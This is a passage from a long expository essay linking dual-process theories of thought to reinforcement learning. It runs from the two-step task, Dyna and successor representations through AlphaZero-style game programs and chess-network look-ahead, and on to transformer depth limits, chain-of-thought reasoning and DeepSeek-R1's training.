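Participants were more likely to repeat their first choice after winning, as model-free learning predicts, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been usual or rare, as planning predicts. Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that uses a weighted sum of the two kinds of value. The median participant's weights were 39% for model-based values and 61% for model-free ones.

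Participants didn't become more habitual during the session, although we would expect the model-free component to grow with practice if it were the kind of habit that overtrained rats develop. *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* reports a similar result from a study of training on the task.

### Did people misunderstand the task?

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued in 2020 that many people who appear partly model-free are really planning with a wrong model. The blog post *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how they came to this idea by accident. Some of their participants had behaved in ways that neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain, so the researchers rewrote the instructions as a story with a physical reason for the rare transitions. They expected this to reduce confusion, but the signs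 of model-free learning also disappeared.

Early results appeared in a poster by Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* The median weight on model-based values was 76% in the version with a story about magic carpets and 79% in the version about spaceships. The poster also reports simulations of a planner that wrongly believes one of the first symbols halves the chance of winning on the next screen. This planner never uses model-free values, but the standard analysis classifies it as a mixture of model-based and model-free.

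The opposite error is also possible. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, by the same researchers, shows that a purely model-free program can, with small changes to the task, produce the pattern usually taken as a sign of planning.

But better instructions don't always remove the mixture. When other researchers gave the magic-carpet story to 59 students, they again found signs of both kinds of control, even after excluding anyone who had failed a question about the rules. A second group saw each symbol in a fixed place, so the same symbol always required the same button. In that group, winning had a somewhat stronger effect on the next choice, but the fitted weights were nearly the same. Misunderstanding therefore probably explains only some of the apparent model-free learning.

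### Habits that store no value

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig question whether habits involve stored values at all. In the model they present in *Habits without values (2019)*, taking an action strengthens the habit directly, whatever the outcome. A simple version of such a rule is:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[1 − H(s,a)]

Each time an animal takes an action, the strength of that habit moves a fraction α of the way toward 1, and the strengths of the alternatives move toward zero. With α at 0.1, ten repetitions raise a habit's strength from 0 to 0.65, and thirty raise it to 0.96, even if the action is never rewarded. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that early psychologists such as William James also thought of habits as products of repetition.

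In the maze, a robot that relied on this rule alone would never stop going left, because each trip would strengthen the habit even when it led to no reward. It would need a separate goal-directed process to break the habit. A robot with stored values would stop going left after a few unrewarded trips.

In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) tested the role of repetition in habits by varying how often people performed a response separately from how much it was worth. More frequent responses led to stronger habits, which had little relation to value-based measures of habit. The result supports a role for repetition but doesn't rule out stored values in other decisions.

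*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) describes another explanation, from Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine. They suggest that people use values only when planning, and that habits are sequences of actions that have fused into a unit. A planner might choose "press the lever, then go to the tray" as a single option and carry out both parts without considering the second separately. ACT-R compiles two rules into one in a similar way.

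Collins and Cockburn object to the two-way division more generally. Planning consists of several operations, including learning what leads to what, judging how good an outcome is and comparing routes. Some of these also serve model-free learning, so an experiment that makes people "less model-based" may have affected any one of these operations. They also warn against treating the division as a mathematical version of System 1 and System 2. Researchers have linked model-based control with goal-directed behaviour but have struggled to link model-free control with habit. The equations also leave out emotion, judgments of similarity and whether a person can explain a choice.

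Their objection convincingly identifies a limit on what the equations can explain. A person may quickly answer that 3 × 4 is 12 without having learned it from rewards. But the equations define two methods precisely, and researchers can ask what lies between them.

### Planning in advance

In 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced *Dyna*, which uses a model to train stored values. After each real step, a Dyna program does the following:

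1. It updates the stored value of the action, using the ordinary model-free formula.
2. It records in its model where the action led and what reward it brought.
3. It picks situations and actions it has met before, uses the model to imagine the results, and updates their stored values as if the steps had really happened.

When the robot in the maze is told that the reward has gone, Dyna updates the model and uses it to simulate trips. Three simulated trips to the left lower the stored value of going left to 5, just as the three wasted real trips did. On its next real trip, the robot goes right without planning at the moment of choice.

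The order of rehearsal affects how many passes the program needs. If it updates the empty door before the choice in the hallway, the value of left falls to 7.5 on the first pass and 5 on the second, so two passes are enough. A related method, *prioritized sweeping*, saves computation by starting with the updates likely to matter most.

Dyna moves the work of planning to an earlier time. This is useful if the robot has spare time between trips and will face the same choice again, but rehearsing choices that never come up is wasted work. Collins and Cockburn mention proposals that people and animals do something similar between trials or during sleep. Daw and colleagues suggest a more direct arrangement, in which a planner trains a model-free system that can later carry out the planner's recommendations without planning again.

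### Storing where actions lead

The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores where an action usually leads but keeps the value of each destination separate. M(s,a,s′) is the number of future visits to situation *s′* that the program expects after taking action *a* in situation *s*, with later visits counting for less if γ is below 1. The value of an action is then a simple sum:

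Q(s,a) = Σ M(s,a,s′) R(s′)

R(s′) is the reward in situation *s′*. The program can learn M from prediction errors, much as a model-free learner learns Q, but the errors are in predicted visits rather than predicted rewards.

The robot's M records that going left leads to the rewarded door in room A once per trip. When the reward disappears, the robot changes that door's R from 10 to 0. The value of going left becomes 1 × 0 = 0, and the robot goes right without searching or relearning.

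Other changes can still mislead the robot. If a builder swaps the corridors so that left now leads to room B, the old M is wrong and the robot has to relearn it. M also depends on what the robot usually does. Suppose the reward of 10 disappears and a reward of 8 appears behind the other door in room A. The robot has nearly always ignored that door, so M predicts almost no visits there, and going left seems worth close to 0 despite the new reward. The robot therefore goes right for 6, although a planner would go left for 8.

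This makes the results of the two-step task harder to interpret. A successor representation would store that symbol 2 usually leads to blue. After a win on blue, it would raise the value of symbol 2, which is the pattern researchers interpret as planning. The 39% weight on model-based values therefore shows that people use the structure of the task, but not that they search through it when they choose.

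### A range of choices about what to store

These methods differ in what they store, and so in which changes they can handle at once:

| What the system stores | Work at the moment of choice | If a known reward disappears | If a passage leads somewhere new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit strengths | Look up the strongest action | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Action values | Compare stored values | Relearns by acting | Relearns by acting |
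| Action values and a model (Dyna) | Compare stored values | Adjusts by rehearsing | Adjusts by rehearsing |
| Expected visits and separate rewards | Add up rewards weighted by visits | Adjusts at once | Relearns expected visits |
| A model only | Search through possible futures | Adjusts at once | Adjusts at once |

The last two columns assume that the system is told about the change before its next choice. Every method except pure planning computes some results in advance, and those results can be wrong if the part of the world they depend on has changed. The best method depends on which parts change often and how much time the system has to decide. If rewards change often but routes stay the same, a successor representation can do nearly as well as planning with far less computation.

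A system can also combine methods within a single decision. Daw and colleagues note that reinforcement learning programs commonly search a limited number of steps ahead and use stored values for the steps after that. With three choices at each step, a program that looks three steps ahead evaluates 27 situations, compared with 59,049 if it looks ten steps ahead. The search accounts for any change within those three steps that the program's model includes, but a change further ahead can still cause the program to choose badly until it updates the stored values.

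## Game programs that combine a fast network with search

Programs for board games have long combined a limited search with estimates of how strong the resulting positions are. *Learning to Play* traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, made these estimates using rules that people had written. In 2017 two research groups independently published programs that learned from their own searches how to judge moves.

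### Learning from one's own searches

Anthony and colleagues called their version *Expert Iteration* and tested it on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The *apprentice* is a policy network, which maps a position directly to a probability for each move. The *expert* is Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates thousands of continuations from the current position, spends more of them on moves that have done well so far, and plays the move it has tried most often. Training repeats four steps:

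1. The apprentice plays against itself, which supplies a varied set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position, with 10,000 simulations.
3. The apprentice learns to reproduce the expert's results, a process called distillation.
4. The expert uses the new apprentice to guide its next searches.

In step 3 the apprentice learns what share of the simulations went to each move, not only which move the expert chose. A network trained on these shares and one trained only on the chosen moves predicted the expert's choice about equally well, but the network trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. If the search divides its simulations 5,100 to 4,900 between two moves, they are probably about equally good, so a network loses little by confusing them. Training on shares penalises that mistake less than a serious one.

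With enough examples, the first apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the plain search it had learned from, so one forward pass was as good as 10,000 simulations. When Anthony and colleagues used this network to guide the search, the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one. Using the network halved the speed of the search, but this mattered little, since doubling the plain search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56%.

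Repeating the loop produced apprentices that beat experts from earlier in training. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex ran ten times as many. A newer version of MoHex was about 250 Elo points stronger than version 1.0 on a larger board, so these results don't show that Expert Iteration was the best Hex program of its time.

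### AlphaGo Zero and its search rule

The other program, AlphaGo Zero, played the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo, including the one that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first trained on human games (DeepMind, 2017), but AlphaGo Zero started from random play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a loop much like Expert Iteration. Anthony and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as Expert Iteration did.

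AlphaGo Zero's network has two outputs. One gives a probability for each move, known as the *prior* because the network supplies it before any search. The other is a value, which predicts the winner on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Each simulation starts at the current position and follows the branches of the search tree. At every position *s* along the way, it takes the move *a* with the highest total of

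Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √ΣN(s,b) / (1 + N(s,a))

N(s,a) is the number of earlier simulations that took this move, and Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions they reached. ΣN(s,b) is the total count for all legal moves *b*. P(s,a) is the network's prior for the move, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Everything after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as a move's count grows.

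The table shows an invented example after 100 simulations, with *c* equal to 1. The square root of 100 is 10.

| Move | Prior P | Count N | Average value Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.60 × 10/81 = 0.07 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.30 | 18 | 0.05 | 0.30 × 10/19 = 0.16 | **0.21** |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | −0.20 | 0.10 × 10/3 = 0.33 | 0.13 |

The next simulation takes move B, although A has a higher prior and a higher average. It continues down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree, and the network evaluates that position once. Suppose the value is −0.90 for the player choosing between A, B and C. B's average drops to (18 × 0.05 − 0.90)/19 = 0 and its total to 0.15, so the following simulation takes A.

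If the search stopped at this point, the counts would be 80, 19 and 2, or 79%, 19% and 2% of the simulations. Training would then push the network's probability for A up from 60% toward 79%. It would also push the value output toward the final result of the game. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where *z* is the result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), *v* is the network's predicted value, π(a) is the share of simulations that went to move *a*, and p(a) is the probability the network gave it.

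Training the network on the search's results could preserve the network's errors. If the network gives a good move a prior probability close to zero, the search may never try it, and training then keeps the move's probability low. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the priors at the starting position of each search during self-play.

### The difference search makes

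The larger of two AlphaGo Zero programs trained for about 40 days, playing 29 million games against itself. In a tournament with five seconds per move, it reached a rating of 5,185. Without search, the same network reached 3,055 by playing whichever move it gave the highest prior probability.

Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 Elo points means that the bare network would win about one game in 200,000. Nobody could check that figure directly, but search clearly gives an enormous advantage. The bare network was still a strong player. Using only a forward pass to choose each move, it was rated nearly as high as AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that used search, ran on 176 graphics processors and had beaten the European champion. AlphaGo Fan's rating was 3,144.

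In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, then the leading chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. Like the masters in de Groot's study, AlphaZero concentrated on a few promising moves, though it examined far more positions than any master does.

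### Training a network to replace the search

If training can store the results of search, a large enough network might make search unnecessary. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested this idea in chess. For every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, they had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after that move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one processor about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict the estimates. To play, the program scores each legal move and picks the best, without considering any replies.

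In fast games on Lichess, the program achieved a rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Memorised positions can't explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that wasn't in the training data. Against other programs on the site, its rating was only 2299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for programs of this kind, since none has played people at the slow speeds of serious tournaments.

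The program also had some help from search in its games on Lichess. When several moves all looked certain to win, it had no way to prefer the quickest, and it sometimes switched between winning plans until it drew or even lost. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all of them had an estimated winning chance above 99%. Estimating each move's value evidently isn't enough to carry out a plan if nothing makes the program stick to that plan on the next move.

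Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs, which gives a fairer measure of how far the network is behind its teacher, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per legal move. The network's Elo rating was 2299 and Stockfish's was 2711. A player rated 412 points below an opponent should score about 9% against them. Increasing the network from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but doubling that to 270 million added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether a larger network would close the gap.

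The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on it, each in three forms:

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network, looking one move ahead | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Even one move of look-ahead helps both programs. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) notes that this has been true since the first AlphaZero, and tries to avoid the need for search by training the policy network itself to look ahead. The table shows a total gain from search of 566 to 693 points, much smaller than in Go. The Go program had more time to search, and Silver and colleagues point out that frequent draws compress the ratings of strong chess players.

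### Exchanging training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search a given amount of training can replace. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training. Over the range where programs were still improving, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points.

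Jones then varied the size of the search tree from 1 position to 512 for networks trained on the 9×9 board. Each tenfold increase in training let a program play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search. A hundredfold increase would therefore replace a search of about 225 positions with a single forward pass. Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training for the same gain in strength, because a search only has to improve one decision, while training has to improve decisions across every position the program might face.

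Trading more training for less search is worthwhile only if the program plays enough moves. Suppose the original training used as much compute as a million searches. Increasing training tenfold would use as much compute as another nine million searches and save 14/15 of a search on every move, so it would reduce total compute after about 9.6 million moves. PRODIGY made the same kind of comparison to decide whether to keep a learned rule.

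Jones's exchange rate comes from a game small enough for the best programs to play perfectly, and more search cannot improve perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago, but those results do not measure the rate at which training replaces search. Chess networks still play much worse without search than with it.

### Look-ahead inside a single forward pass

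A program that plays without search may still look ahead within the network, because later layers in a forward pass can use the results of earlier ones. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested Leela's policy network for look-ahead. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal numbers, or *activations*, for each of the 64 squares.

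"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Leela's network might keep important information at h4 if it works out this line of play, but it would have no particular reason to if it only recognised patterns on the current board.

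Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the best move. They ran the network on the changed position and copied its activations for one square into a run on the original. Copying the tenth-layer activations for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move by a factor of about 6.5 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's destination and the altered square, the most influential other square reduced the odds by a factor of only about 1.7.

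They also found a component in a later layer that often carries information from the second move's destination back to the first move's. Setting one number in this component, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, to zero reduced the odds of the correct move by a factor of more than 4.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A simple program that read the network's activations could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

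The accuracy figure shows only that the information is present, but the interventions show that the network uses it, at least in these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues chose positions likely to need look-ahead, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. The results were weaker when the opponent's reply didn't land on the same square as the first move.

Later work extends the finding. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play, but that this look-ahead varies greatly from position to position. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced the computation behind individual moves in a newer Leela network and found that the network develops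 candidate moves largely in parallel.

These results make it misleading to describe every forward pass as recognition and only the external search as reasoning. The network's computation is still more limited than tree search. It has a fixed number of layers, so it can't continue for longer when a position is difficult, and nobody has shown that it systematically checks the opponent's possible replies. In dual-process terms, the forward pass is fast and automatic, but part of its computation resembles the hypothetical thinking that Evans and Stanovich reserve for Type 2.

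### Right answers that the network discards

Looking ahead correctly doesn't guarantee a correct move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, the network would have chosen the winning move at an intermediate layer but chose a different one at the final output. Tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles and on puzzles the network solves, so a failure to look ahead doesn't explain the mistakes.

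The winning line sacrificed material in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quieter one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its later layers favour safe play. They adjusted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more but missed 129 that it had previously solved.

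When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's usual training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93% of its simulations went to the winning move, so the network's mistakes didn't come from being trained toward the wrong move. The network's value output also rated the position after the winning move higher in 97% of cases, so comparing the two resulting positions would nearly always have exposed the mistake. Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in the newer network, which gave an immediate checkmate a probability of only 28.8% and another move 35.8%. They traced this preference to too much weight on a defensive consideration.

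In this network, a general preference overrides a specific calculation made earlier, whereas in a default-interventionist theory of human thought, deliberation may correct a quick general preference. The network's preference is probably a good one in most games, though. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the full network was rated 2268, and the version without the final layer, where much of the overriding happens, was rated 1670.

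### Newer chess networks

Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve a network's play without search. They started with a recent Leela network, which was rated 2374 on its own. It had learned to imitate a search, but that may not be the best preparation for playing without one, because a player who can't calculate reliably may do better to avoid positions that require calculation. They therefore had the network play against itself without search and rewarded it for good results.

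The best version gained about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8. Miłosz and colleagues caution that part of this gain may be luck, since it was the largest among the many versions they tried. Training lasted only about 2,000 steps, so a longer run might achieve more.

In their tests, the original network was less accurate when the checkmate took more moves. It solved 99.9% of puzzles with a checkmate in one move, 92.6% in three and 58.0% in five. Training on puzzles alone raised accuracy on a general set from 93.9% to 96.8%, but the resulting player was 258 points weaker in complete games. A likely reason is that a puzzle always contains a winning move, while most positions in a game don't, so a network trained on puzzles may learn to attack when it shouldn't.

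The strongest programs still combine the two processes. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) redesigned Leela's network to better represent the board's geometry. This made the full program, including its search, more than 100 points stronger and helped it beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. A better network reduces the amount of search needed to reach a given standard, but it also makes search more effective, so the strongest programs still use it.

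### Why games suit this method

AlphaGo Zero's success without human examples depended on several things that a board game provides. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they built in, starting with perfect knowledge of the rules. The program uses the rules to find the legal moves and the exact position each leads to, so it can simulate a long line of play without the errors that would build up if its model of the game were slightly wrong.

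The rules also determine who has won, so each finished game gives the network a correct result to learn from without a person judging the quality of the play. In Hex, exactly one player must win, and a program can play a simulated game to the end very quickly. If a fallible judge supplied the results, the network would learn the judge's mistakes, and the search would favour moves that exploited them.

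Self-play requires only computation, and mistakes made during it harm nobody. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised processors to generate its games. Self-play also gives the program an opponent that improves at the same rate. Game programs trained this way meet Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for reliable intuition, a regular environment and enough practice with clear feedback, far more fully than any human expert does.

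Small departures from these conditions can cause trouble even in chess. A game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times, but the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained received only the current position, so it couldn't detect an upcoming repetition. They had to add a separate check for moves that would cause one immediately, and the program still couldn't plan to avoid being forced into one later. Researchers have proposed the same loop for language models, whose tasks often have no complete set of rules and no result that a program can score.

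## Language models: immediate answers and written reasoning

A language model, like Leela's chess network, has a fixed number of layers, so a single forward pass can't run longer when a question is hard. But the model runs again for every token it writes, and each new pass can use everything written so far, so it can do much more computation on a question by writing out its reasoning before answering.

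### The limit on a single pass

Most language models are *transformers*, which hold a set of internal numbers for each token in the text. Each layer updates a token's numbers using the previous layer's numbers for that token and earlier ones. A longer question adds tokens, which are processed in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. A calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer.

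Suppose a ball is under the cup in position 1 of a row of five, and someone rearranges the cups three times:

| Starting position of a cup | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle A moves it to | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Shuffle B moves it to | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Shuffle C moves it to | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The ball goes from position 1 to 3, then to 5, then back to 3. Someone following the ball can't tell which column of shuffle C matters until they know where the ball is after shuffle B.

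A network could combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, all at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. This would take only six rounds for 64 shuffles. But longer lists need more rounds, and the network has a fixed number of layers.

In complexity theory, TC⁰ is a class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input. Adding up a long list of numbers is one of them. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer immediately within TC⁰.

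In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied the problem of combining a list of shuffles of five items. They proved that no fixed-depth transformer can answer immediately for lists of every length, assuming the widely held conjecture that the complexity class TC⁰ leaves out some problems in a slightly larger class.

A transformer can overcome this obstacle by writing down the ball's position after each shuffle, so that it needs only one lookup per token. Li and colleagues proved more generally that a transformer with *T* written steps can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* logical operations can solve. Each token records the result of one operation, and the next pass starts again from the bottom layer with that result as part of its input.

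Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the task. Without written steps, the networks mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing among five positions, but even networks with few layers learned the task when they could write out the steps. Intermediate results also give a network more information during training, so the researchers trained another group to predict those results but not read them back. This group did much worse than the networks that could use what they had written.

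*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many steps a network can follow in a single pass. The problem resembles the cups but has 60 possible states. Without written steps, networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 steps, so each doubling of the layers allowed nearly four times as many. Networks that wrote down every intermediate result solved every length tested, up to 128 steps. Networks trained to skip some of the results did no better than chance. A single pass can evidently combine several steps, so this failure probably came from the training rather than from too few layers.

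What a transformer can do also depends on how many steps it writes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how its abilities change as the number of steps grows with input length, *n*. Some of the limits in the table depend on standard conjectures.

| Written steps | Rough number if n = 1,000 | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
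| None | 0 | Solve only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | 10 | Slightly more at best; it still can't always tell whether a route joins two points in a network of one-way links |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| Proportional to n² | 1,000,000 | Tell whether a route joins two points in such a network |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Solve exactly the class P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

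These theorems describe what a transformer could do with the right weights, but training may not find those weights. For example, one problem studied by He and colleagues has a solution that fits in a single pass, but the trained networks got only a quarter of the answers right on long inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

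### What happens within a pass

A model can still perform several steps of computation within this limit. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. They built a substitute network whose internal units, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced how the features influenced one another on a particular prompt, then changed the corresponding activity in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected.

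When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The researchers found that features for Texas became active along the way and helped produce the answer. When they suppressed these features and activated those for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The forward pass therefore included an intermediate result that the model never wrote down, although a more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed to the original answer.

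In another test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. It then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found signs of planning in only about half of the poems they examined.

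Later passes can read the internal numbers computed at the line break, so the plan remains available for the whole line without appearing in the text. The limit on serial steps still applies, because each layer can use only what the layer below has produced.

For 36 + 59, the model used two routes in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other determined that it ends in 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they gave 95. The second route depends on a memorised entry for 6 + 9, which is much like an addition fact in Logan's theory but more flexible. The feature for this entry also became active when the model had to predict the publication date of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. Volume 0 would have been in 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995.

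These examples show that a single pass can do more than retrieve a stored answer. They do not show how often it does, because Lindsey and colleagues chose cases in which their method had worked. They say the method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

### Reflection problems for language models

The bat-and-ball problem can be solved in two steps, by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10 and halving the result. A model that has learned to take those steps instead of the more tempting ones shouldn't need written reasoning to answer correctly.

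Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave 150 new problems of this kind to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. In one type, a colony doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The correct answer is 59 days, though 30 is tempting. The researchers also gave samples of the problems to 455 people.

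| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest models rarely gave the tempting answer, because most of their answers were irrelevant or wrong in some other way. Larger models gave it more often, and the largest GPT-3 models gave it 70% to 90% of the time. Giving the tempting answer apparently requires a fairly good understanding of the question.

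The ChatGPT models did far better, and they usually wrote out some reasoning first. To see whether the reasoning explained the improvement, Hagendorff and colleagues asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation. ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%, and ChatGPT-3.5's didn't change significantly. Written reasoning did help the older GPT-3-davinci-003, whose score rose from 5% to 28% when it was told to use algebra, though it also made many new mistakes.

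GPT-3-davinci-003 improved more when it saw solved examples before answering. On problems like the bat and the ball, its accuracy rose from 0% to 78% after 30 examples. On the doubling problems, seven examples raised it from 12% to 92%. The model answered immediately in these tests, so the examples had improved its first answers, as Boissin and colleagues' short lessons had improved people's.

The later models may have been trained on many similar problems. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote new ones to avoid testing memory of the originals, but problems of the same type have almost the same wording and can be solved with the same formula. Memory is less likely to explain the results of another test, which used 50 questions that each contained a false assumption, like the one about Moses and the Ark. These questions varied much more, and ChatGPT-4 noticed the mistake in 88% of them, compared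 with 18% for GPT-3-davinci-003. OpenAI hadn't published enough about its training methods for the researchers to identify the cause.

Hagendorff and colleagues argued that these models couldn't deliberate internally, so an answer without written steps had to come from a process like System 1. The Dallas example complicates this argument, because the model went from the city to the state to the capital without writing anything. The reflection test is therefore a poor way to separate immediate answers from reasoning in language models.

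### Training a model toward each style

In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether deliberate reasoning is always better. They created 2,000 questions based on ten well-known mental shortcuts and paired each question with an intuitive answer and an analytical one. An expert wrote the initial examples, GPT-4o produced the rest, and the expert reviewed and edited about a fifth of the answers. The researchers then trained versions of two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to prefer one kind of answer over the other.

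On standard tests, the models trained on analytical answers did better at arithmetic and symbolic tasks, such as joining the last letters of several words. The models trained on intuitive answers did better at commonsense questions and wrote shorter responses. Ziabari and colleagues also trained seven versions on mixtures of the two kinds of answer, and accuracy changed steadily with the proportions.

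The experiment shows that training on everyday questions can affect a model's performance on unrelated tests. It is weaker evidence about fast and slow computation, because a model can take as many forward passes to write an intuitive answer as an analytical one. The researchers had adjusted the lengths of the training answers so that each kind averaged a little over 80 tokens. The two kinds differed mainly in content and tone. When the question is whether a fasting diet works, for example, the intuitive answer is that it obviously does because celebrities follow it, while the analytical answer mentions scientific evidence and individual health.

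### Rewarding correct answers

People first got models to reason in writing by using prompts such as "Let's think step by step" or by training them on worked solutions. Developers of reasoning models also use reinforcement learning, through which a model learns by trial and error which kinds of reasoning lead to correct answers.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of this training. The Chinese company DeepSeek began with a model that had learned only to predict text, and trained it by repeating four steps:

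1. The training program chooses a problem whose answer it can check, such as a maths question with a single numerical answer or a programming task with tests. It asks the model to write its reasoning and then its answer.
2. The model makes 16 attempts.
3. The program rewards each attempt for a correct final answer and for following the format. It doesn't judge the reasoning.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

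The size of the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore needs problems the model can already solve at least occasionally.

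DeepSeek called the resulting model R1-Zero. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Letting the model try each problem several times and taking the most common answer raised its accuracy to 86.7%. The model could already write out its reasoning when training began, so the gain came from the training and not from writing alone.

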